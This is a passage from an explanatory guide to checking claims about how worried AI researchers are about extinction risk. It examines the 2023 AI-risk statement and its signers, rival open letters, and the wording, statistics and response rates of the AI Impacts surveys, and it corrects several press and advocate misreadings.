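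The findings don't apply directly to the 2023 statement, because someone can dislike most of a long letter and still accept a one-sentence statement. But the two groups of signers overlap. Vardi, Rosman, Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola, Steve Petersen and Alessandro Saffiotti contributed to the study and signed the 2023 statement. We can't tell from Vardi's signature whether he agreed with the statement or disagreed with the wording and again wanted to draw attention to AI.

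### Overstating the statement

The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, was among the first to overstate it. The headline on its press release said that top AI scientists were warning of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had agreed that the risk should be a *priority* alongside nuclear war, not that the two risks are equally large. A risk can deserve high priority because the outcome would be so terrible, even if it is much less likely than a nuclear war. The Center printed the full statement directly below the headline, so an attentive reader could spot the difference.

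Claims of consensus also appear. Longterm Wiki's *Statement on AI Risk*, an entry on a reference site, lists as a key point that the statement represents "broad international consensus", with signers from the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere. The signers are international, but that doesn't establish consensus. A list of one worried professor from each of 30 countries would also be international, and it wouldn't show what the other professors in those countries think.

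A subtler error is to exaggerate how many signers are experts. According to DigitalRosh's *Statement on AI Risk*, a blog post from around the time of the launch, "more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I." signed. That total is about right for the launch list, but it includes the philosophers, physicists and politicians. About 160 signers had the AI scientist label, and roughly 20 more worked for AI companies in other jobs, such as management or policy, which makes about 180 people, or about half the number claimed. Including staff of nonprofits that work on AI would raise the count somewhat, but it would still be well short of 350.

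None of these examples includes a percentage chance of extinction attributed to the signers. A speaker who attributes one to them must have taken the figure from somewhere else, usually a survey, and the reader should ask to see that survey.

### "Outsiders" and "marketing"

The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Barto, who plainly belong at the top of Anderson's ranking of expertise. Their signatures are strong evidence against the claim, made by some sceptics, that the worried people are not experts at all. A commenter under Schneier's post, for example, wrote that nobody selling AI as an existential threat should count as an expert in anything but hype. Experts can be wrong about the future of their own subject, but that is a different objection.

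Another suggestion is that the statement was company marketing. The reasoning is that a product that might end the world must be powerful, and powerful products appeal to customers and investors. In the rest of the headline that began *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Other headlines made the suggestion easier to believe by mentioning only business people. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) mentions only executives in its headline, though its first sentence lists researchers, executives, experts and "other personalities". *The New York Times* credited the warning to "industry leaders" in a headline that Schneier quotes.

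People with something to sell were a minority of the signers on the launch list, which you wouldn't expect if the statement were mainly a marketing exercise. About 70 of the 376 signers, or 19 per cent, worked for AI companies. Of the roughly 160 AI scientists, about 100 gave a university as their affiliation and about 50 gave a company.

Some signatories belong to both groups. Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse each listed both a university and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan listed Princeton and Google DeepMind. Some academics may also own shares in AI companies or do paid work for them, which the list doesn't show. Still, counting a handful of professors as company signatories would leave most of the scientists outside that group.

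The list of signatories contradicts the claim that the 2023 statement was *only* company marketing. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that some executives signed because it was good for business. It also can't establish Sam Altman's motives, and he could have had a commercial motive and still been sincerely afraid. Executives' conflicts of interest are a reason to give their signatures somewhat less weight, but a sceptic who also discounts a retired professor's signature needs a separate reason.

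### Letters that came later

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the British Computer Society (now called BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT) began collecting signatures for a reply. The reply begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". Its signatories predict that AI will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it, and say that Britain can help lead on professional and technical standards. More than 1,370 people had signed when BCS announced the result.

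Rashik Parmar, the chief executive, said the letter "shows the tech community doesn't believe" that AI ends in "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". Here the sceptical camp is also inferring a consensus from signatures. The letter shows only that more than 1,370 people were willing to sign it. They could be most of the technology profession or a tiny part of it, and other members of the profession had just signed a statement of the opposite view.

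The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* repeated Parmar's claim about the British technology community and attributed it to him. The headline also called every signer an expert. The names BCS highlighted include AI researchers, such as Austin Tate of Edinburgh University, but also the chief executive of Demos and an entrepreneur and philanthropist. Readers can't easily work out how many of the 1,370 signers were AI specialists, because BCS's published list, *The future of AI*, contains only selected signatories and leaves out anyone who had not consented to publication. It is easier to check how many signers were AI specialists on the Center for AI Safety's list.

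People who signed the letter also endorsed several beliefs at once. BCS told them on its sign-up page, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, that by signing they were agreeing that Britain could help lead and implement international standards. Someone who cared mainly about professional standards might have signed for that reason and paid little attention to the opening sentence, much as Schneier overlooked the word "extinction".

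Comparing the totals would be worthless, because they depend on who organised each letter, how widely the organisers advertised it and whether they let the general public sign. A sceptic could add the BCS signatures to the 376 on the Center's launch list and announce that 78 per cent of signers reject the threat. A concerned speaker could reply with the 50,000 signatures on the pause letter and claim an even larger majority for the opposite view.

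In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. When The Daily Beast reported on it in *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, more than 2,000 people had signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former White House strategist Steve Bannon.

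A careless speaker could easily misquote that wording as "there is a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is unsafe". The text makes a consensus on safety a condition for lifting the ban, so the signers presumably think no such consensus exists yet. That is very different from a consensus that superintelligence is dangerous. If half of all researchers thought superintelligence was safe and half didn't, there would be no consensus either way, and the condition for lifting the ban would not be met.

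This statement also calls for a ban, whereas the 2023 one proposed no policy, and that changes who is willing to sign. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety*, leading researchers signed each of the major letters, but the exact signers varied with the ideas in each. Some researchers who accept the 2023 sentence will think a ban unwise, so their absence from the 2025 list does not mean that they stopped worrying. Adding the two lists together would also count Hinton and Bengio twice.

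The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 came from employees of AI companies, which makes it more relevant than a public petition to Coxon's claim about "the people building AI". It also comes closer to showing what share of a group signed, because a company knows how many people it employs. If 200 of a company's 4,000 staff signed such a letter, an outsider who knew both figures could say that at least 5 per cent were willing to support it publicly. The other 95 per cent might disagree, or might worry about their jobs. People can also want to control the pace of development without fearing extinction, so the letter is evidence of that fear only if its text expresses it.

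### Checking one published sentence

On 31 May 2023, Michigan Public (2023) carried an NPR story about the statement. Its opening sentence attributed a stark warning that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity" to "hundreds of tech leaders". A reader can break that sentence into the five parts of a claim.

| Part | In the story | In the statement and its launch list |
|---|---|---|
| Which experts | "Tech leaders" | About 160 AI scientists, mostly at universities; a few dozen company founders and executives; many people from other fields |
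| Which proposition | AI poses an existential threat | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| What quantity | "Hundreds" of people, no probability | About 376 people, no probability |
| What date | The present tense, "poses" | None |
| What source | The statement, which the story quotes in full | The same |

The story makes its source easy to find, and "hundreds" correctly describes the number of signers. "Tech leaders" is wrong in the ordinary sense, since only a few dozen signers ran or helped to run technology companies. Counting every AI scientist as a tech leader brings the total to about 200, just enough for "hundreds", but that is a strange use of the phrase. The story's next paragraph is more accurate. It mentions "tech leaders, CEOs and scientists" and introduces one signer, Scott Niekum, as an associate professor at the University of Massachusetts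 Amherst.

The phrase probably made the statement sound less like expert opinion than it was. A reader who distrusts technology executives would have had more reason to listen if the story had opened with university scientists.

It is more serious to change the proposition from "this risk should be a priority" to "AI poses an existential threat". Most signers probably do think that AI poses an existential threat in some sense, because it would be odd to prioritize a risk you don't believe in, but their signatures don't establish that. Schneier signed while believing the opposite, which contradicts the claim if it is about all the signers. If it is about most of them, it is plausible but unsupported. The present tense may also lead listeners to think the claim is about existing systems, while the Center's press release was about "advanced, future AI systems".

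An accurate opening would have been barely longer: "About 376 people, including roughly 160 AI scientists, have signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority."

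## Checking what a survey asked and which number is quoted

Speakers who want a percentage have to cite surveys rather than signatures. In spring 2023, two prominent people concerned about AI risk told large audiences that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction.

In one version, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit co-founded by former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, told audiences that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 per cent or greater chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". In the other, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Time* that, according to a recent survey, half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

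Their source was the survey that AI Impacts ran in summer 2022, which 738 researchers answered. Both versions are specific enough to test against the survey's questions and results.

### What AI Impacts asked

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers to two kinds of question about catastrophe. For the overall-impact question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

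The extinction-or-disempowerment question asked directly for a probability. It has three variants, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* prints the wording of each:

- The general variant asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".
- The control variant asked about the same outcome, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause.
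- The hundred-year variant, which AI Impacts added in 2023, is the general variant with the words "within the next 100 years" at the end.

Setting the 2022 results beside the two claims shows which words each speaker kept.

| | Outcome | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's organisation | Humans go extinct | Our inability to control AI | Half say 10% or more |
| Tegmark | Human extinction | AI | Half say 10% or more |
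| Control variant | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Human inability to control advanced AI | Median 10% (162 answers) |
| General variant | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | Median 5% (149 answers) |
| Overall-impact question | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | High-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists | Median 5%; 48% say 10% or more (559 answers) |

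Harris's organisation seems to have used the control variant. If the median is 10 per cent, at least half of the answers are 10 per cent or higher, so "half" is correct. The organisation also kept the cause, but it left out "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Its "half of AI researchers" also came from only 162 people. AI Impacts picked them at random from those taking the survey, so they should resemble the other respondents, but in a group that small, chance alone could move a share by about 8 percentage points either way.

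Tegmark also left out the cause, so his sentence describes the general variant, where the median answer was 5 per cent. With 149 answers, that means at most 74 people, just under half, can have said 10 per cent or more. He may instead have rounded up the 48 per cent from the overall-impact question. In that case he turned "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" into "human extinction", which was only one example of an extremely bad outcome. A respondent who feared a permanent worldwide dictatorship could have put 10 per cent on "extremely bad" without expecting human extinction.

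He would also have left out the question's assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone ever builds it, and a 10 per cent chance that the result is extremely bad if they do. That researcher would answer 10 per cent to the overall-impact question, but would put the chance that it is built and the result is extremely bad at 5 per cent.

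As worded, neither claim is supported, because AI Impacts didn't ask about extinction alone. With the missing words restored, Harris's claim is supported, and Tegmark's would be if it said "nearly half" instead of "half". Neither speaker got the number badly wrong, but leaving out those words was more serious because it changed what the number referred to.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

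In both 2022 and 2023, the median was 10 per cent for the control variant and 5 per cent for the general one. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Somebody could also use it to design a virus, for example. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general.

Different people answered each variant, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, so the wording most likely explains the difference, perhaps because a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or formatted. Speakers can quote the control variant to give a higher number or the general variant to give a lower one, and either quote would be accurate if it included the wording.

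Splitting respondents between variants has caused another misunderstanding. In 2023, 2,637 of the 2,778 people who took the survey (95 per cent) answered one of the three variants. Only 655 answered the hundred-year variant, which can make it look as though three quarters of respondents skipped the subject. In 2022, by contrast, only 311 of the 738 respondents answered either of the two variants, so it would be wrong to say that over 700 researchers had estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment that year.

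### The results from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 2024 figures below come from press reports, mainly in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, with the combined median from SMARTmania. A dash marks a figure that neither the main text of Grace and colleagues' paper nor the press reports state. (The paper's main text shows the means for the three variants only in a chart.)

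| Year | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Overall impact | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Overall impact | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | General variant | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Control variant | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | Overall impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | General variant | 1,321 | 5% | – | 47% |
| 2023 | Control variant | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
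| 2023 | Hundred-year variant | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| 2024 | General variant | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | All three variants combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that the median researcher puts at least a 5 per cent chance on extinction or something similar. This is harder to accuse of cherry-picking than "half of researchers say 10 per cent", because the median is at least 5 per cent for every question in this table.

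LeCun's face-palm tweet is commonly paraphrased as saying that most AI researchers consider the risk negligible. In the 2023 survey, most respondents gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a probability of 5 per cent or more. Unless 5 per cent is negligible, or the people who answered were very unlike those who didn't, this result contradicts the paraphrase, though not the tweet itself.

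Figures from different years can be compared safely only if they come from the same kind of row. A speaker could compare 38 per cent from 2023 with 51 per cent from 2024 and claim that the share of worried researchers had risen by 13 points in a year. But the first figure is for the overall-impact question and the second is for the three variants combined. The combined figure for 2023, weighted by the number of people who answered each variant, is about 47 per cent, so the real rise was four or five points.

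The general variant's median rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, but a headline saying that researchers' estimate of the risk doubled would give a poor idea of how many people changed their answers. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who answered the general variant already said 10 per cent or more. If another 3 or 4 per cent of them had said 10 instead of 5, the median would have doubled that year. People like round numbers, and when few of them answer 6, 7 or 8, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

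The paper also contains an error that readers can catch themselves. In the abstract, Grace and colleagues write that up to 51 per cent of respondents gave "at least" a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but later they say the same people gave a chance "greater than" 10 per cent. If 51 per cent had answered above 10, the median for that version of the question would also have been above 10. AI Impacts gives the median as exactly 10, so "at least" must be right. The news site IFLScience repeated the wrong wording because it was quoting the researchers.

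A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the 2024 answers had a lower quartile of 1 per cent, a median of 10 per cent and an upper quartile of 25 per cent. At least a quarter of respondents therefore said 1 per cent or less, and at least a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That may be a little strong, since at least three quarters put the chance at 1 per cent or higher, but there is no consensus on how likely the outcome is.

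### How "disempowerment" disappears

Permanent and severe disempowerment could mean that people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. That would be a catastrophe, but it isn't extinction. Respondents give a single number that covers both.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a 9 per cent chance that it leaves people alive but permanently powerless. Ben thinks the chances are the other way round. Asked for the chance that either happens, both answer 10 per cent. A journalist who writes that both see "a 10 per cent chance of extinction" slightly overstates Ben's estimate and multiplies Ana's by ten. Readers can't tell from the published results whether most respondents are like Ana or like Ben.

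In the *FAQ*, which she wrote in October 2025, Grace says AI Impacts made the question broader than extinction because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, whether or not everyone died. As a result, nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She adds that there is some evidence that the fraction is low, because some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments and AI researchers seem to talk more about problems other than extinction. She accepts that if the fraction is low, shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. "Extinction" may also make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

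This is a significant concession, because Grace has spent years defending the survey and the shorter phrase makes its results sound more alarming. In Anderson's terms, volunteering it counts in favour of her honesty. But it doesn't support the sceptical claim that researchers aren't worried, since someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of humanity permanently losing control of its future is worried about something enormous.

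Even careful researchers shorten the phrase. Grace and colleagues put these results under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, though a chart on the same page gives the wording of the general variant. But a phrase short enough for a headline can still show that the question was broader. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, AI Impacts wrote "human extinction or similar". A Portfolio teaser, roughly translated, said that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10 per cent or more.

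Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used "existential risk" as the label for the general variant. Specialists often use that term for permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but other readers may take it to mean only extinction. Kauk does quote the full question, which he put to 241 language models. He warned that their answers were not independent judgments, since they probably reflect training data that includes published expert polls. A person who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on AI Impacts' figure may therefore get the same figure back.

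### One set of answers, three numbers

Suppose ten researchers answer the general variant with 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 per cent.

- The **median** is 5 per cent. With an even number of answers it is halfway between the middle two, and here both are 5.
- The **mean** is 16.3 per cent, because the answers add up to 163.
- The **share** at 10 per cent or more is 40 per cent, because four of the ten researchers answered 10 or higher.

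If the researcher who said 70 per cent had said 30, only the mean would have changed, from 16.3 to 12.3 per cent. The share depends on the cut-off. Four researchers gave *at least* 10 per cent and only three gave *more than* 10 per cent, so that change of wording lowers the share from 40 to 30 per cent. A speaker who chose a cut-off of 5 per cent could report 60 per cent.

The worst misreading of a 5 per cent median is that 5 per cent of researchers expect extinction. Of the ten researchers in the example, one, or 10 per cent, thinks extinction more likely than not, and six give it a probability of at least 5 per cent. In the real 2023 responses to the overall-impact question, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. A sceptic who says that "only 5 per cent of researchers are worried" is therefore describing a majority as a small minority.

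### Errors in the press

Journalists covering the 2023 survey made smaller mistakes, and they didn't all err in the same direction.

IT Brew (2024) reported an "average estimate of 5%" for the chance of AI causing human extinction, and IFLScience called the same figure "the mean prediction". The figure is a median, and the question also covered disempowerment. On the overall-impact question, where Grace and colleagues give both numbers for 2023, the mean was 9 per cent and the median 5. Readers who take 5 per cent for the mean will therefore probably think the average answer was lower than it was. If they also think the question was only about extinction, they will believe researchers were more afraid of extinction than the data show. IT Brew's wording could lead to both mistakes, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

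Gizmodo reported that, according to the survey, there is a 5 per cent chance of AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity. This combines the wording of one question with the result of another. "Uncontrollable" matches the control variant, which had a median of 10 per cent, while the 5 per cent comes from the general variant, which didn't mention control. The report also makes researchers' guesses sound like a measurement. It would be fair to say that the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5 per cent.

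Other articles did better. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* reported that a majority gave a 5 per cent or greater chance of an "extinction-level event", which is fairly close to the question. It also quoted Grace as saying that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gave the best short report of the survey, although the article was hostile to it. It included both halves of the question and reported that half of respondents had predicted a probability of 5 per cent or more. It also objected to how AI Impacts framed its questions. A critic can think a survey is badly designed and still report its results correctly, and by Anderson's standard, doing so counts in favour of the critic's honesty.

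Pillay (2024) wrote in *Time* that although researchers' views vary widely, "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey he was describing, 70 per cent of respondents thought that society should give such research more priority than it does now. Grace and colleagues call this large majority "broad agreement" in their preprint, but "all" is wrong, because the other 30 per cent did not ask for more priority.

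Sometimes a figure that looks like a survey result comes from another source. The 10% in the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) matches the 2024 AI Impacts median, but it is a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The summary at the top of the article credits the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", in the plural, and changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade". Readers who remember the AI Impacts result could easily take the article as confirmation of it, although Hubinger's estimate is one person's opinion and covers a shorter period.

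### Accurate figures that leave out other answers

An accurate figure can still mislead when it is quoted without results from the same survey that point the other way. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. A sceptic might quote only the 68 per cent figure, while a concerned speaker might quote only the estimates of catastrophe.

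Sceptics could also support their case with a question about other people's worries. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstanding AI research. Eleven per cent answered "almost entirely" and 44 per cent answered "to a large extent", a combined majority of 55 per cent.

This could easily be misreported as "most AI researchers think fears of extinction are a misunderstanding", which changes whose fears they are and what the fears are about. "People" could mean the general public, and "future risks" could mean lost jobs or fake videos. Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a view that the general public misunderstands AI. The rewording changes the claim as much as dropping "disempowerment" does, but it would help the other side of the debate.

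### Whether "5 per cent" means 5 per cent

Even when a speaker reports survey answers correctly, the respondents may not have meant them literally. Few people have practice with small probabilities, and someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might put down 5 per cent to mean "a very small chance".

The evidence for this comes from a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They gave a group of respondents examples of unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A reduction of a full six orders, a factor of a million, would turn 5 per cent (1 in 20) into 1 in 20 million.

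If AI researchers reacted in the same way, hardly any of them would be left above 10 per cent, and every figure in the table of results would be an accident of format. Grace thinks that this is unlikely, and she gives several reasons:

- Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 per cent, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents answered 10 per cent, 50 per cent or more. If 5 per cent secretly means almost nothing, it is hard to say what those answers mean.
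- The effect is extreme, and as far as she knows, researchers have observed it only once. Even if it is real, nobody has shown that "1 in X" answers are more reliable than percentages.
- People who think harder about the subject should come across other unlikely events and lower their estimates. But respondents who had given a lot of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest.

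The second reason seems the best. A respondent might write 5 per cent to mean "tiny", but it is hard to believe anybody writes 50 per cent to mean that. The first is weaker, because people who are used to seeing 5 per cent as a small number may choose it without thinking about the alternatives. The fourth has a selection problem. People who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so their higher estimates may reflect that earlier fear rather than the effect of careful thought.

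The experiment, at least as Grace describes it, also changed two things at once by giving respondents both a new format and a list of rare events. The lightning figure alone could have lowered their answers, and a list of common disasters might have raised them instead.

Still, smaller effects of format are well established in AI Impacts' own surveys. In 2023 some respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would reach a set probability, while others gave its probability by a set year. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of almost 70 years between the date for machines that can do every *task* (2047) and the date for machines that can do every *occupation* (2116), though the two sound nearly the same. If wording can move a date by decades, the estimates of catastrophe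 are unlikely to be exact.

Grace says that respondents' forecasts are rough and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. Even if 10 per cent is a terrible estimate, "The median respondent to AI Impacts' general question in 2024 answered 10 per cent" is still true, because it only describes expert opinion. The survey can't support "There is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, according to science", which is a claim about AI.

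AI Impacts could test how much the format matters by giving a random half of its next respondents the "1 in X" version and showing the lightning example to only some of them. If the median stayed near 1 in 10, the objection to the format would be much weaker. If it dropped to one in several million, both camps would have to stop quoting the percentages as researchers' considered estimates.

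## Checking who answered the survey

In December 2024, 51 per cent of the people who answered the extinction-or-disempowerment question put the probability at 10 per cent or more. A speaker who calls them "half of AI researchers" is guessing that the researchers who answered think much like the roughly nine in ten who ignored the email that year. The speaker is also guessing that the people AI Impacts emailed think much like AI researchers in general.

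If the people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't, the result has non-response bias, and a bigger survey doesn't remove it. For example, if only smokers return a poll about a smoking ban, the result will be as wrong with 10,000 replies as with 100.

### How AI Impacts finds respondents

AI Impacts surveys only people it invites. It lists everyone who recently published at certain conferences or in certain journals, looks for their email addresses, and sends a private link to each person whose address it finds. Unlike the organisers of an open letter, it therefore knows how many people it asked.

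Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 round in the most detail. They collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them and announced the survey in advance. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They sent at least four reminders. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. Payment probably also reduces bias, because people with no interest in the future of AI may still respond for the money.

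| Year | Whom AI Impacts invited | Invitations | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A random half of authors at two conferences | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The 2022 row comes from AI Impacts' wiki, the 2023 row from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 row from Portfolio. The 2023 count excludes 1,607 bounced emails. The 2024 count may include bounced emails, in which case the response rate fell a little less than it appears to have.

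In 2024 AI Impacts also removed respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis. The response rate can't be found by dividing 1,580 by the 19,874 invitations, which gives 8 per cent, because the 19,874 still includes the invitations sent by mistake.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* mistakenly calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey.

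AI Impacts' response rates are fairly ordinary for surveys of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10 per cent. However, the response rate alone doesn't show how biased the results are, because bias can be large at an ordinary rate and very small at a low one.

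### The "4 per cent" response rate

Some people who try to correct claims about the survey make mistakes themselves. Harris and Tegmark had made claims based on the 2022 survey. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Warp News writer Mathias Sundin replied that the question behind those claims "had a response rate of four percent".

AI Impacts sent the 2022 questionnaire to 4,271 people. Of these, 738 responded, and 162 answered the question about losing control of AI, which is 3.8 per cent of the people who were sent the questionnaire.

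The division is correct, but the result isn't a response rate, because the total includes people who were never asked the question. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random subset of respondents. Of the 576 respondents who didn't answer this question, 149 answered the general variant instead, and many others saw neither.

Suppose a pollster phones 1,000 people and 170 agree to talk. She tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to ask about taxes or schools, so about 85 people answer the question on taxes. The response rate for that question is about 8.5 per cent by Sundin's method. If she had asked all 170 people both questions, the rate would have been 17 per cent, even though the same number of people had agreed to talk.

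Sundin also divides 162 by 738 and calls the result, 22 per cent, low. This figure mostly reflects how many respondents AI Impacts chose to ask.

Sundin could fairly have complained that a small group makes a result less precise, and that many people quit the 2022 survey early. Only 536 of the 738 respondents (73 per cent) finished it. The overall-impact question, which was meant for everybody, got 559 answers, or about 13 per cent of the people invited. That is probably the fairest response rate for the 2022 questions about catastrophe. It is lower than the 17 per cent AI Impacts quotes, but more than three times Sundin's figure.

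His headline also goes too far in saying that half of AI researchers *don't* believe there is a 10 per cent risk. A low response rate can leave the original claim unsupported, but it can't show that the claim is false, because the people who didn't respond might have given higher, lower or the same answers.

Sundin's correction of Harris and Tegmark is misleading, but he gets other things right. He gives the overall response rate as 17 per cent, and he objects that authors at two conferences don't represent all AI researchers. He also usefully corrects the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who claimed in *The New York Times* that over 700 top academics had answered the question.

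Readers may also see a real response rate of 4 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that figure comes from the UCL survey, a different survey with different problems.

### Researchers who disliked the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many researchers who think the risk is exaggerated also declined for this reason, the survey is missing many of the people most likely to give low answers.

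Grace replies that very few people drop out. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. In the FAQ, she calculates that even if everyone who quit or skipped the extinction-or-disempowerment question had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5 per cent.

That deals with people who started answering and then stopped, but Dietterich never started. Grace and colleagues counted another 492 people in 2023 who opened the survey and left without answering anything. Grace says they could have seen at most three pages of questions, of which only the third mentions extinction. Even if all 492 had answered and given a probability below 10 per cent, the share of respondents giving 10 per cent or more, across the three variants, would have fallen only from about 47 to 39 per cent.

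However, Dietterich also said that the questions were like those of previous years, so he already knew what to expect. Others who knew what to expect could have declined without opening the survey. About 15,200 people with working addresses, 82 per cent of the total, never opened it, and we can't infer their views from the drop-out figures.

In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they didn't want to take part. Twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned not wanting the survey to have certain effects, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Grace says this suggests that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high.

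If she is right about the 10 per cent, the 2024 figure would fall only from 51 per cent to about 46 per cent, assuming that all of those people would have given answers below 10 per cent and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. But twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are very weak evidence, and people who ignore a survey will usually ignore a link to explain why.

Some critics of the survey have answered it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and later regretted it because he thought the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction". If he and others like him decline the next survey, its respondents will look more worried even if nobody has changed their mind.

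### Busy researchers and keen ones

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also received an invitation and didn't respond. (Melanie Mitchell, the professor who fact-checked the claim about half of AI researchers, is a different person.) Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts people who get less email or are keen to be heard, and that these people tend to be more junior.

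Grace and colleagues have data on this. They took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, looked them up in public sources and compared them:

- People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66 per cent as common.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average invited researcher.
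- People in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to respond as the average.

So Mitchell seems to be right that established researchers respond less often. But uneven response rates distort the result only if the underrepresented groups would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. They also report that industry and academic researchers both had medians of at least 5 per cent.

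Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they were about one in ten of those invited, so adding the women who didn't respond would change the overall result very little. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for the lower response from this group would make researchers look slightly more worried.

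The comparison can't show whether the people who replied held different views from those who didn't, because Grace's team could look up only public facts about non-respondents, such as how often they had been cited, and not what they thought about extinction. Two professors with the same age, department and number of citations can disagree completely about the risk, and that disagreement may be why only one of them replied.

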